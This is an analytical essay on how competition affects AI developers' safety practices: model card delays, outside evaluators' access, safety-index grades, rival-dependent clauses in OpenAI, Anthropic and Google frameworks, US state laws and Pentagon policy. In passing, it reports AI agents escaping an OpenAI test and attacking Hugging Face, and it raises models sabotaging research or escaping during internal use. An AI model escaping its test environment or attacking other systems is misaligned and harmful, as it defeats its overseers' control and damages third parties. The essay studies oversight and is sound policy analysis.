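The delay before a system card appears is the easiest figure to calculate because it takes only two dates. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, according to Promptfoo (2025), a company that tests AI models for security flaws. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April. xAI demonstrated Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025), and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is a more recent example.

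| Model | Public release | Date on the card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Up to 42 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | None |

Delays in publishing model cards are easy to overestimate when the original publication date is missing. The date on the Grok 4 card is that of its last update, so an earlier version may have existed. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that there was still no card eight days after the launch, so the true delay was between 8 and 42 days. Google DeepMind's own list, *Model cards*, also shows when the company last updated each card. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that was 27 June 2025, so anyone relying on the list would calculate a delay of 94 days instead of 22.

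The starting date is also debatable. Google called the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro a preview and planned to publish a fuller technical report after the general release. The April card was early if the delay is counted from the general release. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and it became available to everyone on 13 October. Counting from the announcement would change the delay from zero to 13 days.

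A Google spokesperson first told Fortune (2025) on 2 April, two weeks before the card appeared, that the company had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". Fortune reports that in August British lawmakers accused Google of failing to honour a commitment it had made at an international summit, and called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments". xAI gave no reason in its card for publishing it late. The company had launched Grok 4 a day after its existing chatbot made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", and that incident was a good reason to publish safety results promptly.

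If Google's explanation is true, the testing was on time and only the paperwork was late. A delay is therefore better evidence about openness than about testing. Openness still matters, as Grok 4 illustrates. Its model card reports that it correctly answered 60% to 71% of the questions on a practical virology test, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI had installed filters to block requests about biological weapons, but the card describes the product on sale in August, so readers can't tell whether the filters were working in July.

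A system card can be published promptly and still be poor. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a system card while the UK's AI Security Institute was still running experiments on the model. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) says its card for Grok 4.5 is mainly meant to describe what the model can do and where it is most useful. Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six pages, and an AI governance expert quoted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) called it "meager". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, with separate sections on outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation. This evidence suggests that Google became both quicker and more thorough.

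Part of the improvement may come from the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a report on a new model by the time they release it. xAI also wrote its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) to comply with SB 53. A delay of zero in 2026 may show only that a company obeys the law, so the measure will be less useful for telling companies apart.

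OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. A model without a card has no delay to measure, so leaving it out of the average makes the developer look better. Three delays from two companies are also too few to rank the industry. Adding Meta, Anthropic or a Chinese developer such as Z.ai would require the dates when each model was first available to the public and when its card was first published, not last revised.

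### Days of outside testing

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveyed nine developers in spring 2026. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) prints the answers of the five that replied. One question asked for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release. Only two companies answered it, and both chose "more than two weeks".

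A question about the longest period given to any evaluator makes a company that favours one evaluator look more generous than it is. Suppose one developer gives one evaluator 15 days and five others a day each, while a competitor gives all six 15 days. Both would tick the same box, although the first developer gave evaluators 20 days in total and the second gave 90.

The access evaluators get matters as much as the time they have. OpenAI told the institute that it had given at least one evaluator a version of its model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and that it had shared the model's written reasoning with evaluators who needed it. Google switched off the safeguards relevant to each evaluator's subject. A week with such a version could reveal more than a month with the finished product. Counting days would also make OpenAI look negligent for METR's decision not to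 evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, which METR made partly because it lacked the capacity. Z.ai's count, by contrast, is zero because it commissioned no outside tests of this kind.

Evaluators may also have tested a slightly different model from the one the public received. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they had released the same version that went through the final safety tests. Google said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing. It chose the answer that its documentation described all such changes, but added that the model's card had not mentioned them. OpenAI's answer is unusable because the institute seems to have also printed Google's answer in OpenAI's column.

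Safety tests run before a model's public release can still come after the danger has begun, because the company may already be using the model internally. OpenAI said that its outside tests finished only after many teams inside the company had started using the model for normal work. If a model can sabotage research or escape, three weeks of testing before the public launch gives no protection during those weeks of internal use.

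Comparing figures like these can produce alarming percentages that mean little, because only the figure for GPT-4 covers all the testing. GPT-4's testers had about six months and METR had four weeks with GPT-5, a fall of 84%. Using Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra instead makes it 98%. People then repeat the percentage without naming the models or the testers, which makes it impossible to check. A claimed cut in testing time is credible only if it comes with a traceable source for who tested which models and on what dates.

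### Staff, computing power and promises

Companies rarely publish the share of their resources that goes to safety, though it seems more informative than a number of days. The institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety. Z.ai answered "10+" and counted people who work on immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers.

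The share of staff or computing power devoted to safety can mislead even when it is measured accurately. If a company grows from 1,000 employees to 6,000 and its safety staff grows from 100 to 300, the safety share halves while the number of people doing the work triples. Whether the larger safety staff is enough depends on how much more dangerous the models have become. The safety share of computing power also depends on what counts as safety. Training on people's judgements served both safety and sales at OpenAI, so reclassifying it could change the share more than a real cut would.

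Counting breaches of a company's safety framework avoids this problem, because the company has written down what it meant to do. But this measure makes companies that promise little look better. The institute found no published framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, so these companies have no breaches to count. xAI has a framework, but the institute judged that it contains no procedure linking a crossed danger threshold to a deployment decision. A company can also rewrite its policy so that conduct that would have been a breach is now allowed.

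Companies' own reports on whether they follow their frameworks are hard to compare. Google told the institute that it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. OpenAI may be behind the others, or it may be stricter about what counts as finished. Breaches are most informative when the promise was specific, like OpenAI's commitment to test for misuse by training models further in dangerous subjects.

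### Grades from outside reviewers

The *AI Safety Index* combines many such measures. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Staff at the institute collected public documents, news reports and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) in the areas they knew best, choosing how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six area scores.

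| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The column on risk assessment is the most relevant to cutting corners, since it covers tests for dangerous abilities and the access outsiders get before release. Its grades differ from the overall grades. The top three companies share the same grade, and xAI, which fails overall, does better than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

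Risk assessment makes up only a sixth of the overall score. If OpenAI stopped testing altogether and its risk assessment grade fell from C+ to F, its overall score would drop by about 0.4 points to 1.9, and it would still rank third. The other five areas include things that have little to do with testing, such as military contracts, whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement against developing superintelligence.

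Changes between editions should be interpreted with similar care. OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from fourth place to seventh, but the institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert had joined the panel. xAI also didn't return the survey, for the first time since the first edition. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little, and can't independently verify what companies tell it.

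Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the Index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, since their customers can add the safety controls they need. These objections affect how much to trust the grades, but even a perfectly neutral panel's grades would not isolate the effect of racing, because the experts grade each company against an absolute standard rather than against what it would do without rivals. The reviewers criticise Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI. A company like that might do just as little testing without competitors, in which case racing would not explain its F.

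### Three explanations for a short test

Suppose a developer tested its last flagship model for 30 days and its new one for 15. The developer may have rushed because of a rival, or it may have had better tools or only a minor update to test. Grok 4.1, for example, is an update to an existing model, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes testing largely similar to that of Grok 4.

The developer decides what counts as a minor update. Google told the Future of Life Institute that, under its safety framework, its last new flagship was Gemini 3 Pro, not the later 3.1 Pro. That may well be a fair technical judgement, but a company in a hurry has a reason to call a new model a minor update, so this explanation can't be treated as entirely separate from competition.

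*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. "Competitive dynamics", a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance that such a race would cause a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths) within five years at about 17% if safety practices did not change, and below 10% with realistic precautions. These opinions about the future show how seriously experts take a race to the bottom, but they do not measure what developers did when a rival got close.

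### Comparing tests before and after a rival's launch

One way to separate the three explanations is to check whether a developer shortens its testing after a rival's unexpected launch. The launch immediately changes the competition but not the testing tools or the model being tested, so if testing then gets shorter, competition is the most likely reason.

The most useful baseline is the testing plan a developer had for a model already in testing when its rival launched. Suppose the developer planned 30 days of tests for its flagship and finished in 18. Over the same weeks, it planned 12 days for a robotics model that doesn't compete with the rival's product, and finished in 10. If better tools saved two days on every model, the rival's launch accounts for the other 10 of the 12 days cut from the flagship's tests. If the tools instead shortened every test by a sixth, they saved five days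 on the flagship, and the launch accounts for seven. Researchers would have to repeat this comparison over many launches and report both estimates.

Without the plans, comparing average testing times before and after a rival's launch would be biased and could hide a real cut in testing. A model tested for 60 days is six times as likely to be in testing on any given day as a model tested for 10 days. The models in testing when the rival launches will therefore tend to be those with long tests, which could raise the later average enough to offset the cut.

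The launch also has to be a surprise. OpenAI wanted to release GPT-4o before a Google conference whose date was already public, so the pressure had affected OpenAI before Google announced anything. Even a surprise launch shows only the effect of extra pressure. A company that has faced close competition for years may have dropped its slower tests long ago, and this method wouldn't detect that.

Developers also release few models. Suppose testing times have a standard deviation of 10 days across models, and a competitor's surprise launch shortens them by five days. Researchers would need about 63 models that faced a surprise launch and 63 that didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. Departures from planned testing times should vary less. If their standard deviation is four days, about 11 models in each group would be enough, and several companies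 together could supply these in a few years.

With enough launches, the same design might also separate the effect of seeking dominance from that of ordinary commercial pressure. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) notes that frontier developers have to keep customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models. The launch of such a model threatens a developer's revenue but brings nobody much closer to a decisive strategic advantage. If rivals learned of an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research, it could threaten both their revenue and their chance of gaining that advantage. If developers shortened their tests only after news of the research model, that would be the best evidence yet that the prospect of dominance matters. Revenue alone could explain their behavior if they reacted just as strongly to the cheaper model.

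The data would have to include each test plan as it stood before the rival's launch, each test's start and end dates, and the staff time and computing power it used. Researchers would also need a list of the tests that the developer dropped, the release dates it considered, and any reasons it recorded for changing them. Dates alone are not enough, because a developer might respond to a rival by adding computing power and finishing the same tests sooner, which would not be cutting corners.

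### Evaluators inside the companies

Few people outside an AI company see its test plans, but outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI and might see them there. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute about a pilot in which METR assesses the risks from automated AI research and loss of control at regular intervals, rather than studying one model shortly before its launch. An evaluator who is at the company every month could record a test plan before a rival's launch and check afterwards whether the company followed it.

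Whether the public would learn the result depends on the terms of the testing agreement. Under the terms OpenAI has described for testing before release, evaluators need the company's approval to publish their pre-release findings, but they can freely publish their own tests of the released model. METR has published under this arrangement and reported that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards, and Google has the final say over the summaries of outside tests in its own cards. A company could easily argue that test plans and release dates are commercial secrets. Evaluators could address this objection by pooling several companies' records and publishing only how many planned tests the companies dropped in the weeks after a rival's launch, compared with other weeks.

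Readers would also have to trust the evaluators. Mills reports concerns that some of them have close ties to the industry and share investors and funders with it. Among its evaluators, OpenAI listed only METR and the American and British government institutes as having no financial ties to the company. Google pays its evaluators and says payment never depends on their conclusions.

Evaluators working inside AI developers could also observe models that are never released, which measures based on release dates miss. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Some precautions are also hidden from outsiders. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work.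 The usual measures would not count this delay in Anthropic's favor, or show whether a rival's launch had shortened it.

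## Safety policies that loosen when a rival moves ahead

Outsiders can rarely see how a close rival affects a developer's safety work, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each written in their safety frameworks that their safeguards may depend on what competitors do.

### OpenAI's exception

Announcing the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI listed a new exception to its safeguard requirements among the changes. It covers the case where another developer builds or releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own requirements in the same field, such as biology or hacking, on three conditions:

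- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up.

The exception makes most sense for misuse. Suppose terrorists carry out ten attacks a year using a rival's unprotected model. If OpenAI's model would add 0.1 attacks a year with strong safeguards and 0.5 with weaker ones, weakening the safeguards raises the total by about 4%. OpenAI doesn't define "meaningfully", so it would have to decide whether 4% is too much.

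The reasoning is much weaker for a model that might cause a disaster on its own. If a rival's model has a 5% chance of causing one and OpenAI releases another with the same independent chance, the overall risk nearly doubles, to 9.75%. Yet the exception also covers AI self-improvement, where OpenAI's main worry is that people could lose control. The first condition ought to rule out almost any loosening there.

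Competitors can affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't use the exception. A group of OpenAI's leaders judges whether each model's safeguards are sufficient, and one factor it considers is the risk that other companies' models already pose. The three conditions don't apply to that judgement.

### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The October 2024 version kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do whatever its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company wrote that it "cannot commit to following [the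 industry recommendations] unilaterally".

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and turned some future requirements, including much stronger security against theft, into recommendations for the industry. It adds that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

The February revision turned an existing exception into the general rule. A footnote in the October 2024 policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

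Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, but those circumstances now depend on its competitors. The promises concern "highly capable" models, which could greatly speed up research in fields where fast progress might "rapidly disrupt the global balance of power". Of the three companies' rules, these come closest to addressing a decisive strategic advantage.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
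|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument | To delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
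| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's table has only the first three situations. The fourth follows from them and is the danger described in race models. A single careless competitor is enough to cancel the promise in the second row, even if all the others are careful.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment mainly with public disclosure. It now publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals it describes as "not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve each report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve. This procedure makes more people inside the company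 answerable for the decision, while OpenAI's exception requires that company to tell the public it is lowering its safeguards.

#### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic called this a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

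But Anthropic gave up a commitment because of what it expected competitors to do, and did not claim that a careless rival had already forced it to. It wrote in February that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. The same sentence appears in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July.

The policy presents this as a way to protect society, but the statement to Business Insider is equally consistent with ordinary commercial pressure. Anthropic would have lost both customers and influence over safety during a long pause, and the published reasons don't show which loss mattered more to it.

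### Google's condition

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* contained a similar condition. Google wrote that some safeguards do much less for society if only one company adopts them, and that its use of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's exception, since it could apply before anyone else has built a dangerous system. Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that no single company can slow AI development without help from regulators.

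### The case for depending on rivals

A careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. In Gan's model, restraint by one of three companies achieves only about a quarter of what a rule covering all three would. The argument assumes that the careless company would carry on much as before. If it were hurrying mainly because of the careful one, a pause might lead it to slow down too.

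Promises that depend on rivals can also encourage restraint. If Anthropic will match competitors who can show that they are careful, those competitors lose less by being careful. This resembles the models in which each firm stops because it expects the other to stop too. A company that promises to pause unconditionally doesn't give its rivals this reason to be careful, because they would benefit from the pause even if they took no precautions themselves.

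Amodei's "race to the top" relies on example instead of promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking recruits who had joined because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. After a few did, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice. This is his own account. The approach works best for practices that hurt a company less than losing good researchers would, and a pause of several months would probably hurt it far more.

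The change was also more honest if Anthropic's leaders would have abandoned the old commitment as soon as a rival pulled ahead. In that case, outsiders were better off knowing, because governments might otherwise have relied on a pause that was never going to happen.

### The case against

If every company may relax its safeguards when a rival is careless, the least careful company decides how careful the others have to be. Each company also judges for itself whether its rivals are careless, and it benefits from concluding that they are. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes critics who go further. Many consider the February revision a broken commitment, and some now think companies' safety promises are worthless. They ask why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic, of all companies, says it can't keep.

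OpenAI's exception also drew criticism, according to Fortune (2025). Its third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom by keeping OpenAI more careful than the rival that triggered the exception. But OpenAI could still lower its safeguards a lot if that rival is careless enough, and the condition works only if OpenAI knows how careful the rival is.

#### Three companies that watch each other

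Suppose companies A, B and C each score 90 out of 100 for their safeguards and would like to stay there. At each review, a company may lower its score to five points above the score it believes its least careful rival has. It always does so, but never goes above 90.

If everyone's beliefs are accurate, all three companies stay where they are, because each sees its rivals at 90 and the rule would allow no less than 95. If C abandons the rule and drops to 20, A and B drop to 25 and can still truthfully say that they are more careful than C.

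The safeguards can also collapse without anyone being reckless. This could happen if each company underestimates its rivals by ten points, perhaps because much of their safety work is secret. At the first review, all three believe their rivals are at 80 and lower themselves to 85. At the second, they believe their rivals are at 75 and drop to 80. After ten reviews they are all at 40, and each has believed throughout that it was more careful than the other two.

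What happens next depends on information and on fixed minimums:

- **Smaller errors.** If the companies had underestimated each other by only three points, the five-point margin would have covered the error and they would have stayed at 90.
- **Better information later.** If they learn each other's true scores after reaching 40, the rule makes each of them rise by five points at every review until they are back at 90.
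- **One company with a minimum.** If only A refuses to go below 70, B and C keep falling, because each looks at its least careful rival, which is not A.
- **Two companies with a minimum.** If A and B both refuse to go below 70, C believes they are at 60 and stops at 65.

The example is harsher than OpenAI's actual rule. If three companies fell from 90 to 40, they would meaningfully increase the overall risk, so the first condition should stop them. OpenAI must also confirm that a rival has been careless before it acts. But each step down is only five points, and a company that judged each step separately might not find any of the increases in risk meaningful.

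### Has any company used these rules?

OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it was lowering its safeguards because of a rival. Since the exception requires an announcement, OpenAI has probably never used it. Competition may still have weakened its safeguards, because OpenAI can loosen them without the exception. Executives reportedly rejected warnings about monitoring in order to keep to release dates, and OpenAI decided not to run the extra tests for misuse on newer models. It can also change the framework itself, as it did in April 2025 when it removed persuasion from the risks covered, on the grounds that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm.

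Anthropic's promises may soon face their first real test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold its policy uses to define highly capable models. A developer can meet this threshold by observing or expecting AI progress at double the normal rate, largely because AI is automating research. Anthropic based its finding on what it expected from future models and gave no date for them.

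Whether a model has met this threshold is partly a matter of judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed it by mid-July. Zinner reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as normal, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

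If a highly capable model is imminent, Anthropic should work out which row of the table applies. It would struggle to find clear evidence that OpenAI will not soon have a similar model, or strong evidence that every competitor near that level is careful. Without either, it would not have promised to delay, just when its models were becoming most dangerous. According to Zinner, the company was still "evaluating the implications".

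Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. In November it halted the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

### What the state laws change

California's SB 53 requires reports on new models. It also requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

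These laws let a state enforce a company's promise for as long as the promise stands. If OpenAI included its exception in its SB 53 framework and then lowered its safeguards without announcing the change, California could fine it. But neither state sets a minimum level for safeguards. A company can lawfully include an exception that applies when rivals are careless and then use it, or remove a commitment and publish its reasons.

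Anthropic's February revision also shows that a company's best-known policy may not be its legally binding one. In a footnote, Anthropic says it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. It could therefore drop its commitment to pause from the *Responsible Scaling Policy* without necessarily changing the document that California enforces.

Fines are up to $1 million for a violation in California and for a first violation in New York, less than a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in each day. Even so, a legal duty to keep promises gives companies a reason to promise less, and lawyers will usually prefer wording like "we may adjust" to "we will stop".

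The laws could help more by giving companies better information about each other. In the three-company example, accurate information kept everyone at 90 as long as no company was truly careless. Published frameworks provide some of that information, but a rival's framework is a poor guide to how well it monitors the models it uses internally. The states would have to set a minimum for all three companies to stop the fall when one of them is careless.

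## Government-led and company-led racing compared

A company can't force its rivals to meet a minimum safety standard, but a government can order every developer in the country to test a model, delay a release or stop work. However, governments also compete with each other, and officials who fear a foreign rival may want to move faster than any investor does.

Few races are run entirely by governments or entirely by companies. DuPont and then General Electric ran the American plutonium works at Hanford for the government. A government can own a project, pay for it, buy what it produces or just encourage it. Private companies build all the leading American AI models today, and the US government has so far mostly bought their products and encouraged their work.

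### What changes when a state leads

| | Companies lead | A state leads |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning | Revenue, market share and influence | Security, or dominance over other states |
| Enmity | Usually moderate, since a losing company can still sell something | High if officials expect the winner to subjugate them |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets, though staff leave and talk | Classification, with prison for leaks |
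| Outside regulators | Possible | The state may exempt itself |
| Liability | Damages up to what the company is worth | The state can often refuse to be sued |
| Investor pressure | Strong | None, but officials have budgets, elections and superiors |
| Power to stop everyone | None | Within its own borders |

These differences could make a state more or less careful than a company. Suppose a company will be worth $1.5 trillion if it wins, $1 trillion if it loses, and nothing if a disaster bankrupts it, however much the disaster harms other people. Its break-even risk is 0.5/1.5, or 33%. If the disaster did $10 trillion of harm and the company had to count all of it, the break-even risk would fall to 0.5/11.5, or about 4%.

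A government has more reason to count that harm, because much of it would fall on its own citizens. But suppose it also values losing at minus $4 trillion, because it expects the winner to dictate terms. Its break-even risk is then 5.5/11.5, or 48%, which is higher than the company's even though the government counts the harm.

Lawsuits make companies take some of the harm they cause into account. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Governments are harder to sue. In 1987 a US appeals court threw out awards to people who blamed their cancers on fallout from the Nevada bomb tests, because the law protected the government's policy decisions from such claims.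 Congress did not set up a compensation scheme until three years later, decades after the above-ground tests had ended.

### What Washington has asked for

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* quotes a passage in which the commission asks Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with them. The recommendation covered money, contracts and priority for supplies, but attached no safety conditions. It would also have left the companies' investors in place, so it could have added national rivalry to the existing commercial pressure.

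The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, told senior officials in an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". None of the companies' published safety policies contains a statement this blunt. The memorandum gives no estimate of either risk and no definition of alignment.

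Several of its orders put the principle into practice:

- The military must be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and this becomes a main criterion for choosing suppliers.
- Officials must treat testing and certification rules that slow down fielding as "blockers", and weigh risks as if the country were at war.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.
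- The office in charge must rank AI projects by speed and impact and report on them every month.

The 30 days have to cover delivery and integration as well as any military testing. METR had four weeks just to evaluate GPT-5. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department now measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. That is slightly unfair, since the memorandum also calls for measures of "mission impact", and a tool that kept failing would score badly on those. But a tool that failed once in 10,000 uses could score very well until one of those failures had serious consequences.

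This is strong evidence that a government will knowingly trade safety for speed, but the trade concerns military use of AI. The memorandum contains no instructions for companies on how to train or test their models. The prize it describes is "Military AI Dominance", a lead over adversaries that the United States believes it already has and wants to extend. That could fall far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

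Other parts of the government have asked for more care. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes a White House memorandum that requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust and steerable, and requires contracts to specify these qualities. The memorandum also moves testing in-house, whereas under President Biden a civilian standards body tested frontier models with the companies' consent. Officials who need a system quickly will now be closer to the people who decide whether it is good enough.

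#### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's January strategy also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any such restriction and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, follows the litigation over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was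 a security risk.

The government has a reasonable case that elected officials, not a company's executives, should decide how a country fights, and commanders don't want a supplier who might change a system during a war. But if an executive agency alone decides what is lawful, the limits are only as strict as its own reading of the law. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that nobody has settled whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should set those limits.

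Anthropic was objecting to particular uses, so the dispute doesn't show the government punishing a company for testing too much. It may still affect how careful companies are, because a supplier that sees a rival lose government business over usage restrictions has a reason to ask for fewer. Some of those restrictions exist because a model isn't yet reliable enough for the job.

### When Washington slowed a model down

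In June 2026, the same administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff the model would go first to a short list of trusted partners, with the government approving access "customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the White House's cyber and science offices, which worried about what malicious users could do with the model. Earlier that month, according to Lawfare, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

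A company that delays a release on its own loses customers to its rivals. The government can reduce that loss by imposing delays on several companies, which no competitor could do. It acted even though its leaders talk constantly about winning, so a government that wants to race can still impose delays when it sees a specific danger.

But officials only controlled who could use the finished model. They did not slow its training or restrict its use inside OpenAI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from one of OpenAI's own tests, and a list of approved customers can't prevent such an escape. The delay also applied only to American companies. If officials had believed that China was a few weeks from an equally capable model, they might have decided differently.

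#### An accord with audits and no speed limit

In September, developers then called for a wider slowdown. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reports that Trump replied to them, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed an accord at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's main terms. Each company will set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check that they work, and form a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Duball adds that the controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment and stop the models from hacking into other systems. The accord therefore covers models in internal use, which the June request did not.

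The board committee might have helped at OpenAI, where executives reportedly dismissed two employees' warnings about poor monitoring. An auditor who heard the same warnings could have taken them to directors who weren't responsible for the release date. This would have helped only if the auditor had looked at monitoring and the directors had been willing to delay a product.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him saying the companies would be "policing each other". That would be hard for competitors who can't see each other's internal tests. But according to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

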